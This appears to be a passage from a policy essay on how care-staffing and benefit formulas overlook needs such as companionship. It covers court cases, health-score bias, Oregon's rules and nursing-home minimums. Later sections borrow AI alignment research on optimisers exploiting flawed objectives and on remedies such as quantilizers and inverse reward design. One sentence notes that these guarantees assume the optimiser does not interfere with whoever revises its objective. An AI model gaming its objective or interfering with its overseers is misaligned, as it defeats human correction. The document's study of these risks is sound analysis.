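The faults with diabetes and cerebral palsy were coding errors. For someone with diabetes, the result was the same as if the designers had never thought of the disease, because getting sicker from it added no hours. But the designers had thought of it, so a programmer could find the mistake by comparing the software with the published method. That comparison would not reveal a need that the method itself omits. In the amputee's case, the form had a suitable question and the assessor's answer was true in a narrow sense, so correcting the problem would take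 a better question or a more sensible assessor.

The courts ruled mostly on how the state had introduced the formula and hardly at all on what it counted. In 2016, a federal judge found that the state had not given people adequate notice of the change (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). In May 2018, a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula without a properly adopted rule. The department responded with an emergency rule, and Griffen held the department in contempt (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*). The state's supreme court later overturned the contempt order (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt of court order*).

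The state could not go back to nurses' judgement in the meantime. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that a federal Medicaid official told Arkansas the government "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Such a policy is reasonable because two nurses may give similar people very different hours. But it also removed the one part of the old system that could respond to a need nobody had listed.

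Idaho's formula produced a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities. An assessor interviewed the person and somebody who knew them well, usually a guardian or relative, and software turned the answers into a sum of money, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* explains. Services could not cost more than this unless the person appealed. Midpage (2015), a summary of an appeal ruling in the case, describes the tool as having weights, variables and a constant, which suggests a formula of this kind:

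budget = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an answer or score from the assessment, each w is the money it adds to or subtracts from the budget, and c is the same for everyone. In July 2011, Idaho changed all three, and many budgets fell. Lowering c cuts every budget by the same amount. Lowering a weight cuts the budgets of people with that need, and removing a variable gives the need zero weight unless another variable partly reflects it. A person who receives only the final figure cannot tell which change lowered it.

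The people affected received only the final figure. In their complaint, they said their budgets had fallen by as much as 42% without explanation, according to Courthouse News Service. When they asked how the state had calculated the cuts, the state called the reasons "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them. The court ordered the state to release the unredacted spreadsheets, including earlier versions of the tool, to participants who asked for the method.

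Richard Eppink, the group's lawyer, described its experts' findings in an interview that the ACLU published in 2017. Idaho built the formula from historical records but threw out two thirds of them because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. The state's own tests found unexplained differences between regions, and the formula had statistical flaws. Eppink was arguing one side of the case, but the judge, Lynn Winmill, also ruled against the formula. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, he found in March 2016 that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights".

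The problem that the experts described in Idaho was the state's unreliable estimate of what people would need. Eppink's account doesn't depend on the assessment leaving out a particular need. An earlier injunction had restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. A later settlement gave people copies of their full assessments, including the scoring book. It also required a written "health and safety" standard for what somebody must show to get a higher budget, according to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The standard lets people argue for a need that the formula misses.

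Idaho then moved to a different assessment, and the argument about secrecy started again. In 2023, a judge ruled that the state must either disclose the new assessment's manual to people who needed it for an appeal or find another vendor (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). The following year, the court tried to speed up the case by appointing a special master, an outside expert who helps the judge manage it (ACLU of Idaho, *K.W. v. Armstrong*).

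### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in Science in 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as more nursing attention and easier appointments. The score used a patient's past insurance claims to predict how much their care would cost over the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically considered for a place, and doctors were prompted to consider anyone in the top 45%.

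The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score, using the number of chronic illnesses and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the threshold for automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. High blood pressure and diabetes also tended to be more severe in Black patients.

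The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that Black patients had more difficulty getting care and that doctors may have treated them differently. Whatever the reason, the score rated patients who had received less care as needing less.

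To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also tested a more practical remedy by training new models on the same kind of data but with different targets. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, 26.7% were, still well below the share in the simulation.

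The score's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was a poor stand-in for illness. Illness had some weight in the score because sick people usually cost more. But an illness that never led to a bill added almost nothing, however serious it was, so the score gave close to zero weight to the illnesses of people who could not get care. The new target reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A chronic illness counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and the people who have most trouble seeing a doctor are the least likely to have a diagnosis.

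The software in the study dates from the middle of the last decade, and regulators have responded since. Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the score, and told it either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024, the federal health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers, from May 2025, to look for decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The score used age and sex, so the rule would have covered it. But the rule focuses on a tool's inputs, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in what the score predicted.

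### Why the damage differed

Among these cases, only Australia's target leaves out whole kinds of care by design. Allied health care there fell by about ten minutes per resident per week, a small loss for each person, and homes might have made much of the cut without the target. The larger losses reported in Arkansas and Idaho involved coding errors or a badly estimated formula.

Part of the reason is that the numbers had different purposes. Australia's target sets a minimum for the counted care, and a home may provide as much other care as it can afford. In Arkansas and Idaho, the number capped what the state would pay for, so a need that added no hours or money got no paid help unless the person won an appeal. The American health score ranked patients for a limited number of places, and a patient ranked too low lost the place to somebody else. A staffing total can work in more than one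 of these ways. In Oregon it is a minimum, but a manager penalised for exceeding it will also treat it as a maximum.

The cases also differ in who could notice the loss. Somebody in Arkansas whose hours fell by a third knew at once and could call a lawyer. A patient whom a hospital never invited into a programme had no way of knowing, and researchers needed access to thousands of medical records to find the pattern.

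In every case, though, someone could compare the number with a second record, as Lu did with the unpublished nursing-home scores. The second record was the previous year's hours or budget in Arkansas and Idaho, blood tests in the American hospital, and, in Australia, the minutes that homes had to report even though they didn't count. Facilities that use a staffing tool with no line for company rarely keep a comparable record of how much company residents get.

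## How can an objective protect needs that nobody has measured?

If nobody records how much company residents get, nobody can use the records to check whether a staffing total leaves time for it. Protecting that need then depends on how people write the objective, or on limits on whoever pursues it. Most of the remedies that regulators and researchers have proposed protect needs that somebody has thought of, and only a few help with needs that nobody has.

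### Making assessors write down a zero

One remedy is Oregon's rule that staff who use the state's own tool must enter a zero wherever a resident needs no help. The zero gives an inspector some evidence that somebody considered the need.

In 2023, Oregon proposed that every tool list each of the 22 elements separately, show the zeros, and carry a new date after each quarterly review even if nothing had changed. Providers disliked the rule. Many commercial tools take their times straight from residents' service plans, which homes already keep in electronic records. According to *Community-Based Care Acuity-Based Staffing Tools*, the operators' slides for state senators, the rule meant entering the same data twice, and many providers abandoned their own tools. The operators also complained that the state had put conditions on the licences of facilities that met or exceeded their staffing requirements.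 The number of facilities under such conditions rose from 33 in December 2022 to 107 the following September.

Two state officials, Knight-Coyle and Neufeldt (2023), addressed the same committee that day. In *Acuity-Based Staffing Tool overview*, they acknowledged that the tools were a financial burden for providers and that state staff had interpreted the rules inconsistently. They also reported that investigators had substantiated 357 violations since July 2022, in a state with 576 facilities. Their figures don't show how many violations involved missing paperwork and how many involved missing staff.

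The typing takes little time. A home with 60 residents has 1,320 entries to keep up to date. If each resident needs no help with ten elements, 600 of the entries are zeros, and typing them at five seconds each takes 50 minutes a quarter. Asking the questions takes much longer, but the rule exists to make staff ask them. A more serious problem is that a hurried assessor can enter 600 zeros without asking anybody, and the record will then show "none" for needs nobody asked about.

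The state's 2024 guide lets commercial tools keep such findings in the service plan, which avoids the double entry and still gives an inspector some evidence that somebody asked.

None of this protects a need that is missing from the list. Such a need would naturally go under the last element, additional care, but the Oregon Department of Human Services lets a facility omit that element if it provides no such care. So if nobody does anything about a resident's loneliness, the facility has nothing to enter. An open question about what the resident needs and isn't getting would be more useful here than requiring the facility to enter another zero.

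### Reserving time

A floor protects time for a need without anyone having to work out exactly how much that need is worth. In the 100-minute example, a care worker who follows only the measured score spends all the time on personal care, and the woman's welfare is 20.0. The table shows what happens if her facility first reserves some minutes for company.

| Reserved for company | Left for personal care | Welfare |
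|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 99 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 22.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 22.4 |
| 40 | 60 | 21.8 |
| 64 | 36 | 20.0 |

Any reserve below 64 minutes is better than none. A manager who guesses 10 or 40 minutes does nearly as well as one who knows that 20 is best, so a rough minimum is enough.

A small reserve helps only if the first minutes spent on the omitted need are worth more than the last minutes of listed care they replace. In the example, the first minutes of company are worth a great deal to her, while the last minute of care adds about 0.1 to her welfare. If each minute of company added only 0.05, any reserve would leave her worse off.

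A reserve recovers less welfare when the manager is cutting paid hours. With only her 50 listed minutes of care, the woman's welfare is 14.1, and a ten-minute reserve for company raises it to 17.3. In this case a larger reserve would always be better for her, and the only argument against it is cost.

A facility can reserve time for company only if somebody has thought of it. Unassigned time can also cover needs that nobody has named. Suppose the woman wants to go outdoors as much as she wants company, and no form mentions either. A worker who notices both and splits 20 unassigned minutes evenly between them raises her welfare to 24.2, compared with 22.4 if the worker spends all 20 on company. But unassigned time is easy to lose, because when somebody's shower overruns, the extra minutes will come out of it.

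### The federal minimum for nursing homes

The largest recent attempt to set a floor was the American government's 2024 rule for nursing homes. According to CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), each home would have had to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. Any nursing staff could have provided the remaining 0.48 hours.

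A minimum like this can partly make up for what an assessment leaves out. If a home's staffing tool calculated 3.2 hours per resident, the rule would have required about 17 minutes more, which staff could have spent on whatever the tool missed. If the tool calculated 3.6 hours, the minimum would have added nothing, however much the tool had missed. The rule also counted only nursing staff, so a home could have paid for extra aides by employing fewer activity staff, which is also the worry about Australia's care minutes.

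LeadingAge's *CMS Repeals Nursing Home Minimum Staffing Standards* reports that two provider associations, LeadingAge and the American Health Care Association, challenged the rule in a federal court in Texas. They won in 2025. According to CMS, the judge relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The ruling concerned the government's legal powers, so it isn't evidence about whether the minimum would have helped residents. A federal court in Iowa also struck down the staffing requirements in June 2025. Congress then blocked enforcement, and CMS's repeal took effect in February 2026.

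CMS argued that the rule imposed the same minimum everywhere, regardless of the local supply of workers or how much care a home's residents needed. It cited a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses. Rural and tribal homes said they might have to close because they couldn't find the staff. The National Indian Health Board added that closures would remove elders from their communities and break cultural bonds. This is a serious objection to any floor on staff hours, because when a home closes, a resident may have to move far from her family, and the staffing figure doesn't measure that loss either.

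Supporters of the rule point to the lives it might have saved. *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), a partisan report by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic minority staff, cites a projection by University of Pennsylvania researchers that the rule would have saved 13,000 lives a year. CMS estimates that the repeal will save $55.1 billion over ten years, or about $5.5 billion a year. These figures imply a cost of about $424,000 per life saved. If the residents would have lived another two years on average, that is $212,000 per year of life. The real cost would probably have been lower, since CMS's estimate generally ignores the exemptions that some homes could have obtained. The rule would also have saved fewer lives if homes couldn't hire the nurses.

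CMS's summary table of the repeal's costs and benefits has no line for residents' deaths or well-being. The benefits are the savings, and the costs are about $326 million a year in extra Medicare spending and a small sum for managers' time reading the new rule. Residents' lives have zero weight in the table, so apart from any effect on Medicare's bills, the totals would be the same whether the repeal led to 13,000 deaths a year or none. CMS does discuss residents' access to care in the text.

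The regulation still requires "sufficient" staff to maintain "the highest practicable physical, mental, and psychosocial well-being of each resident". Unlike any staffing-hours requirement, this wording is broad enough to cover loneliness and needs that nobody has named. But residents' assessments and care plans determine what the standard means in practice, so a need that nobody asked about can be left out again. Inspectors also can't use payroll records to check well-being, as they can to check hours.

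Since the repeal, federal policy has turned to recruitment. CMS (2026) launched a $275 million programme with the states that offers nurses and nursing students up to $40,000 in loan repayments for working in nursing homes. At $40,000 each, the money would cover at most 6,875 people, fewer than one for every two of the country's 14,752 homes. Senate Democrats have proposed a bill that would require a nurse in every nursing home at all times.

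### Staffing above the average

Day-to-day variation in demand gives hospitals another reason to keep time in reserve. Two simulation studies tested how large the reserve should be, both using the Safer Nursing Care Tool and 2017 data from general wards in English hospitals.

*Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing* (Saville, Monks and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of setting a ward's regular roster. The usual roster matches average demand, a lean one provides 80% of that, and a generous one provides enough staff for nine days out of ten. Even with borrowed and temporary staff, the usual roster left wards more than 15% short of staff on 32% of patient shifts. The lean roster raised that share to 65%, and the generous one lowered it to 21%. The generous roster left wards with more than 15% too many staff on just under 10% of patient shifts.

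*Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021) added costs and deaths to the model for three of the four hospitals. Moving from the average roster to the generous one raised staff costs by 5.5%, from £133 to £140 per patient per day, and provided about 24 more minutes of nursing time. The risk of death fell by 4.5%, or one life saved for every 665 patients admitted. Patients also went home slightly sooner. After allowing for the value of the freed beds, each life saved cost £8,653. The lean roster cut staff costs by 10.8% compared with the average one, mainly because shifts went unfilled, but raised the risk of death by 8.3%.

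These results depend heavily on the estimated effect of low staffing on mortality, which came from a study of one of the hospitals. At the low end of that estimate's margin of error, each life saved would cost about £27,000. The generous roster would still be reasonable at that price, but the case for it would be much less striking.

Griffiths and colleagues point out that nurses the tool classes as "surplus" still do useful work on their own ward. A nurse with a spare half-hour can sit with a frightened patient whether or not anybody has listed fear as a need.

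The size of the reserve still depends on measured needs, though. Suppose two wards have the same average demand, but demand is steady on one and varies widely on the other. The steady ward gets almost no reserve, even if its patients are unusually lonely. On the other ward, nurses will be free to talk with patients only on quiet days. The simulated hospitals also moved spare nurses to wards that were short by the tool's measure, which would take time from unmeasured needs on one ward to cover measured needs on another. This was rare because few wards had nurses to spare. Even with the generous roster, redeployed staff worked only 0.9% of all hours.

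A more recent study by the same research group defines understaffing without a list of needs. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used five years of data from 185 hospital units and counted a ward as understaffed on any day when its staffing fell below its own average. Needs omitted from a tool can't distort this measure, but a ward that has been short of staff for years will look adequate on about half of its days. The study measured the effects of understaffing by deaths, readmissions and length of stay, so it wouldn't detect patients who had nobody to talk to.

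Care homes have less financial reason than hospitals to copy the generous roster. In the hospital model, savings from shorter stays offset more than half the cost of the extra staff. A care home charges residents for as long as they live there, so it would not make these savings and would have to justify the extra staff by the good they do.

### Holding omitted needs constant

AI researchers have studied this problem more abstractly, asking how to stop an optimiser from depleting whatever its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in a model that an optimiser pushes omitted attributes to their lowest levels, and they analysed several remedies in the same model. For the remedies, they assume that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the last and uses at least as much of the limited resources. Formally, utility U is concave, the constraint C is convex,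 and both are smooth.

The simplest remedy forbids the optimiser to change anything it isn't optimising. Write s_J for the listed attributes and s_K⁽⁰⁾ for the starting levels of the omitted ones. The designer defines the proxy as true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels:

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾)

Proposition 2 covers an optimiser that may visit only states in which the omitted attributes keep their starting levels. The proxy equals true utility in all of those states, so any gain in the score is an equal gain in welfare.

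In the 100-minute example, suppose the woman starts with 50 minutes of care and 50 of company. If the manager has to keep the 50 minutes of company, her welfare can't fall below 21.2. If the manager finds ten more minutes, for instance by shortening the paperwork, they go to care and her welfare rises to 22.6. The best split of the original time is 80 minutes of care and 20 of company, but the manager can't reach it because that would mean taking company away. If she had started with no company, the rule would leave her with none.

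The larger difficulty is that a manager has to know how much company a patient gets in order to keep it constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to require a system to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. They describe earlier proposals that try to avoid this problem by limiting changes to the world as a whole. Armstrong and Levinstein, for example, suggested a penalty based on how much the world with the AI system differs from the world without it.

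The equivalent in a care home would be a limit on how far a new roster may depart from the old one, for example in total hours, the number of staff in the lounge after lunch, and how often a resident sees the same carer. This would protect some needs that nobody has named, because the old roster happened to meet them. It would also preserve any neglect in the old roster and make good changes as difficult as bad ones. The penalty tested in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had this last problem, since it worked only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

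### Revising the objective as things change

Another remedy lets the optimiser change anything but has a person check the results and rewrite the objective at regular intervals. On its own, this guarantees nothing, because the optimiser could raise its score by taking an hour of company from a resident to add one second of care. Under Proposition 3, if the designer can't rule out such trades, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the optimiser off at once.

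Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore keep the condition from their Theorem 3 that the optimiser wastes nothing it takes from an omitted attribute. A manager who moves staff minutes from keeping residents company to care meets this condition, but one who cuts paid hours doesn't, because residents don't get those minutes back in any other form. The guarantees that follow don't cover managers who cut hours, who may well be the more common kind.

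Proposition 4 turns Theorem 3 into a procedure. At each review, the designer rewrites the objective to list the attributes where an extra unit of resources currently does the most good. Welfare then improves between reviews as long as the state of the world can't leave the neighbourhood in which the theorem holds. It can move at most ε × δ, where ε is the maximum speed of change and δ is the time between reviews.

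Suppose the woman's facility starts with 50 minutes each of care and company, and moves up to five minutes a month from company to care. With monthly reviews, it reaches the best split after six months, and the reviewer can see that another minute of care is worth no more than the minute of company it would replace. If the facility reviews the objective once a year, the manager reaches 100 minutes of care in ten months, and the reviewer finds her with no company and a welfare of 20.0, below where she started. A facility that changes its rosters quickly therefore needs to review the objective more often. Oregon's quarterly reassessments update the minutes for each element, but they don't include a check of whether the elements are still the right ones.

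Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each review, the objective lists only the attributes where extra resources do the most good and the least good, and the optimiser holds everything else constant. Suppose the woman has 50 minutes of care, 50 of company and none outdoors, and values time outdoors as much as company. Extra time outdoors would do her the most good and extra company the least, so the facility moves 25 minutes from company to time outdoors, leaving her with 25 of each. Her welfare rises from 21.2 to 24.1. At the next review, extra care would do her the most good, so the facility moves ten minutes from company to care, and her welfare rises to 24.4. Repeated reviews lead to the best possible split of her time, which gives her a welfare of 24.5.

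These results solve only part of the problem. The designer in the model knows every attribute that matters and can judge the benefit of a small increase in each, but the objective can include only a limited number of them. Regular revision therefore protects a need that somebody knows about but has left out of the current objective. If nobody has realised that the woman longs to go outdoors, repeated reviews won't add that need to the objective. The guarantees also assume that the optimiser doesn't interfere with the person who revises the objective.

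Revision also works only if people survive the first mistake and are still able to correct it. Marklund and colleagues note that most past examples of AI systems exploiting flawed objectives were harmless, and that designers could usually fix the objective afterwards. Their theorem about catastrophe concerns an objective that stays fixed while a highly capable system pursues it. A care home is normally in an easier position because a manager can change a bad roster the following week, although that is too late for a resident who has died after a fall.

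### Treating an unlisted need as uncertain

A staffing program could also treat a missing line as a lack of information about a need's worth rather than as a zero. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed a method of this kind for AI systems in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, a designer writes an objective for a robot that must cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's test map contains no lava, so the objective doesn't mention it. A robot that takes the objective literally will cross lava whenever that is the shortest route.

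Their method treats the written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted. If w is a possible set of true weights and ŵ the set that the designer wrote down, then by Bayes' rule:

P(w | ŵ) ∝ P(ŵ | w) × P(w)

P(ŵ | w) is high when ŵ produces behaviour on the test map that scores well under w. That map had no lava, so the written objective would have worked equally well there whether lava was harmless or deadly. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava and, if it plans cautiously, goes around it.

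The same reasoning could apply to a staffing tool whose designers tried it only in homes with plenty of staff. Carers there sat with residents anyway, so the rosters would have worked well whether company was worth a great deal or nothing. The lack of a line for company in the tool's objective is therefore no evidence that company is worthless.

How much this helps depends on how the program handles its uncertainty. In the 100-minute example, suppose the true weight on company is 1, but the program assigns equal probability to 0 and 2. A program that maximises expected welfare uses the average weight, which happens to be right, and chooses 80 minutes of care and 20 of company. A cautious program that starts from an even split and refuses any change that could make the woman worse off will stay there, because the even split would be best if the weight were 2. Her welfare is 22.4 with the first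 program and 21.2 with the second, compared with 20.0 if the program gives company zero weight.

The method protects needs that are missing from the objective but present in the data. The robot can be cautious about lava only because it can detect lava. A staffing program that receives only assessed minutes has no information about companionship, so it can't identify which rosters would reduce it.

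### Inferring preferences from how things already are

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of evidence, the state in which a robot finds its environment. People have usually been acting on their preferences long before the robot arrives, so it can work backwards from what it finds to the preferences that would have made people leave things that way. If the robot enters a room and finds an intact vase in the middle, the people who live there have presumably been walking around it. The robot can infer that they want the vase intact, even though nobody has told it so.

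A program for a care home could learn from old rosters and staff movements in the same way. If carers at a busy home have spent half an hour in the lounge every afternoon for years, although no task requires it, somebody probably thinks it worthwhile. Of the methods that use inference, this one comes closest to protecting a need nobody has named, because the program could protect that half-hour without identifying whether its value lies in company, reassurance or something else.

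Inferring needs from what carers do works badly where people have gone without care. In a home that has been short of staff for ten years, carers never sit in the lounge, and the program could infer that nobody wants them to. The American health score had a similar flaw, since it rated patients who had received less care as needing less. To avoid this, a program would need data on what staff were able to do as well as what they did. The half-hour that carers spent in the lounge is convincing evidence only because they had other work waiting.

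Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophe applies whether an objective is written by hand or based on preferences learned from data. But its assumptions fit a roster equally poorly in both cases.

### Optimising less hard

The remaining remedy is to leave the objective incomplete and limit how hard anyone pursues it. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a precise way to do this. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as the rosters experienced managers would write, ranks them by the objective, and chooses one at random from the top fraction q.

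Suppose ten managers would give the woman 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 minutes of company. The managers who give the least score highest. A program that picks at random from the three highest-scoring managers gives her 5, 10 or 15 minutes, and her welfare averages 22.1. A program that can choose any roster gives her none, and her welfare is 20.0.

This method guarantees a limit on the expected amount of any kind of harm, even one that nobody has listed or thought of. That amount is at most 1/q times what it would be if the program picked one of the ordinary actions at random. If one in a hundred of the managers' rosters leaves no time for drinks, then with q at 30% the chance that the program chooses such a roster is at most about 3.3%.

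The guarantee depends on the managers' habits, so if nearly all of them leave residents alone in the afternoon, the program will too. The guarantee also weakens as the selection gets stricter. An owner who accepts only the leanest 1% of rosters could make a rare harm a hundred times as likely.

Marklund and colleagues, whose Goldilocks' Law also favours limited optimisation, distinguish objectives that judge a system only by outcomes from ones that judge its actions directly, for example by training it to imitate people. Judging by outcomes is attractive because a system might find a way to do something nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer. A care home gives up much less by staying close to the rosters experienced managers already write, because people already know how to write a decent roster.

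## Which audits reveal a need that the measure omits?

An audit can reveal that the woman needs company in the afternoon only if it can find needs that the tool doesn't list. Many audits can't, because they compare the tool's figure with the records behind it, or the roster with the figure. The woman's facility would pass both checks, because her entries for bathing and dressing are up to date and five workers are on the shift, as planned.

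### Oregon's inspections

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1521* (2024) requires the state to check staffing whenever it surveys a facility, renews its licence or investigates a complaint about abuse, injury, safety or staffing. The state must determine whether the facility's tool meets the rules, whether the facility recalculates its staffing often enough, and whether it consistently staffs to the tool's levels. A facility can pass these three checks even if nobody sits with the woman. But the state must also determine whether the facility meets the "scheduled and unscheduled needs of all residents" at all hours. This check isn't limited to needs on the list, so an inspector who pursued it could discover that she is lonely.

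At first, much of the enforcement concerned the tool itself. When a facility breaks the rules, the state can attach a condition to its licence, such as a limit on admissions or an order to employ more staff. Operators had complained that some of the 107 facilities under such conditions had enough staff. The Oregon Department of Human Services (2024) largely agreed, writing to a senate committee that many of the conditions resulted from technicalities rather than insufficient staffing. Batlan (2024), in *Support for SB 1521 (-2), Clarifying Acuity-Based Staffing Tool Requirements*, asked lawmakers on the operators' behalf to reserve conditions for substantive failures.

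The old law required a condition for any facility that didn't consistently staff to its tool's levels or recalculated too rarely. Since the 2024 amendment, a facility that uses a tool must receive a condition if it isn't meeting residents' needs, while the department has more discretion over other failures. This should lead inspectors to check whether residents' needs are being met. That check could reveal a need the tool omits, but it is harder than checking whether a form is out of date.

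The Oregon Department of Human Services tells inspectors to check acuity-based staffing through interviews, observation and records. On a routine survey, inspectors interview staff on arrival and then choose which residents to review. In a complaint investigation, the choice depends on the allegation. Staff will probably mention residents who have fallen, lost weight or hit somebody before they mention one who sits quietly in her room. Inspectors also compare each resident's assessed minutes with her service plan and the care she receives. If all three leave out company, they will match even if she needs it.

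If Oregon confirms a violation and finds that residents' needs are going unmet, it may send the facility a longer form, the Department of Human Services' *Acuity-Based Staffing (ABST) Facility Staffing Standard Questionnaire* (2024). The form covers much of the work that a total in minutes can miss. It asks about the building's layout, residents who need two workers, fire evacuation, agency staff, and how often office staff cover care shifts. None of its 14 questions asks what residents want and aren't getting.

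Inspectors have also had little time for open-ended questions. Knight-Coyle and Neufeldt reported 862 complaints about staffing tools at 481 facilities between July 2022 and November 2023, and said the state had too few reviewers to keep up. *Safety, Oversight, and Quality Unit February 2025 Rapid Response Report* (Alvarez & Marsal, 2025) found that only 8% of assisted living and residential care facilities had received a renewal survey within two years of their last visit. The unit had more than 4,000 complaints waiting and closed fewer than 200 cases in December 2024. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take over a year and a half even with no new complaints.

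That month, 557 new allegations about staffing tools arrived, almost one for every facility in the state. Many complaints to the state's abuse investigators also lead to an allegation about the staffing tool, whatever the complaint was about. Alvarez & Marsal doubted that such a large volume helped much in identifying which facilities had problems. They also found that the investigators' guide lacked instructions on what to observe in a building or in the care itself.

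*Strengthening Regulatory Oversight* reports that the state now ranks these complaints by seriousness. This is sensible, since a suspicious death should come before a missed outing. But a complaint that nobody talks to a resident will presumably wait longest, and conversation is also what staff put off longest on a busy shift.

Iowa's inspectors can cite a nursing home for insufficient nursing staff, a standard that leaves room for judgement. They cited 66 homes 87 times in fiscal year 2026, more citations than in any other state, according to News From The States' *Iowa nursing homes lead the nation in short-staffing violations* (2026). The figure may reflect strict inspectors as well as short-staffed homes. Kauffman (2026) reports in *Ten Iowa care facilities cited for abuse have federal ‘gold trophy’ status* that ten homes cited for abuse in 2025 or 2026 were eligible for abbreviated inspections.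 If homes earn shorter visits through good results on existing measures, inspectors will spend the least time looking for other problems in the homes that score best.

### Payroll checks

American nursing homes must report their staff's daily hours to the federal government in a form that auditors can compare with payroll. The comparison catches invented hours, such as those California accused Brookdale of reporting. It can also show that shifts went unfilled on a roster that looked full.

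Payroll records show who worked and for how long, but not what they did or what residents needed. If five workers were paid for the woman's shift, the hours are correct whether or not anyone sat with her. Payroll can reveal an omission only if auditors also track workers whose hours don't count toward the target. Australia's figures cover two such groups, physiotherapists and leisure staff. A sharp fall in leisure hours would be a reason to visit a home, although it wouldn't prove that residents had lost anything they wanted.

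Collecting patient ratings for longer makes a staffing estimate steadier, but it doesn't reveal a need that the ratings omit. In their test of the Safer Nursing Care Tool, Griffiths and colleagues found that 20 days of ratings, the recommended minimum, gave an average margin of about one and a half posts either way for the number of staff a ward should employ. With 180 days, the margin was about half a post.

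### Asking nurses whether the shift had enough staff

A better audit compares the tool's figure with the judgement of someone who saw the shift. Griffiths and colleagues did this in the same test of 81 wards. The nurse in charge answered three yes-or-no questions about the previous shift: whether there had been enough nursing staff for quality care, whether understaffing had left necessary care undone, and whether it had caused staff to miss breaks.

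The researchers looked for a staffing level above which the answers stopped improving much. If the tool counted all the necessary work, adding nurses above its figure should make little difference, because the staff could already do everything. But the answers kept improving at about the same rate above the figure as below it. The tool may therefore leave work out or allow too little time for the work it includes, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

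Differences between wards give a better clue. At the same shortfall, the odds that nurses reported having enough staff were 46% lower on surgical wards than on other wards. If nurses on a medical ward reported enough staff after 78% of shifts, the study average, nurses on a similar surgical ward would do so after about 66%. The researchers suggested that arranging transport and escorting patients to and from surgery might explain the gap. The comparison showed which wards to examine, but identifying the likely omission also took knowledge of surgical wards.

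After the researchers allowed for shortfalls, specialty, turnover, single rooms and the day of the week, differences between wards accounted for about 22% of the remaining variation in the answers. Some of those differences could come from needs that nobody has identified, and some from head nurses having different standards. An auditor could test the second explanation by having the same nurse judge several wards.

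The answers have other weaknesses. In one hospital, a training error led staff on some wards to consistently enter "yes" when they meant "no", although excluding that hospital barely changed the results. Nurses also judge staffing by what they are used to, so a nurse who has never had time to sit with patients may consider a shift well staffed even if nobody had time to do so.

Staff judgement can detect omissions unrelated to the number of patients or hours. *Exploratory study of staff perceptions of shift safety in the critical care* found that staff in three English intensive care units felt much safer on shifts where more of their colleagues had a specialist qualification, though the study covered one hospital trust and used a new, unvalidated scale. Bedside nurses' ratings of whether their workload is safe are also fairly consistent. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit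 Hospitals*, hospital averages of those ratings had a reliability of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. That is enough to compare hospitals, but it leaves a good deal of noise.

These audits would be more useful if they also asked, "What did you have no time for?" A yes-or-no answer can show that a ward is short of staff, but someone has to describe the work left undone before anyone can add it to a staffing tool.

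### Missed-care surveys and red flags

Missed-care surveys identify which tasks were missed, since nurses choose from a list. They can reveal a need that a staffing tool omits if the list includes a task that the tool leaves out. For instance, the European questionnaire would reveal that patients lacked company, but the one the Irish nurses completed would not.

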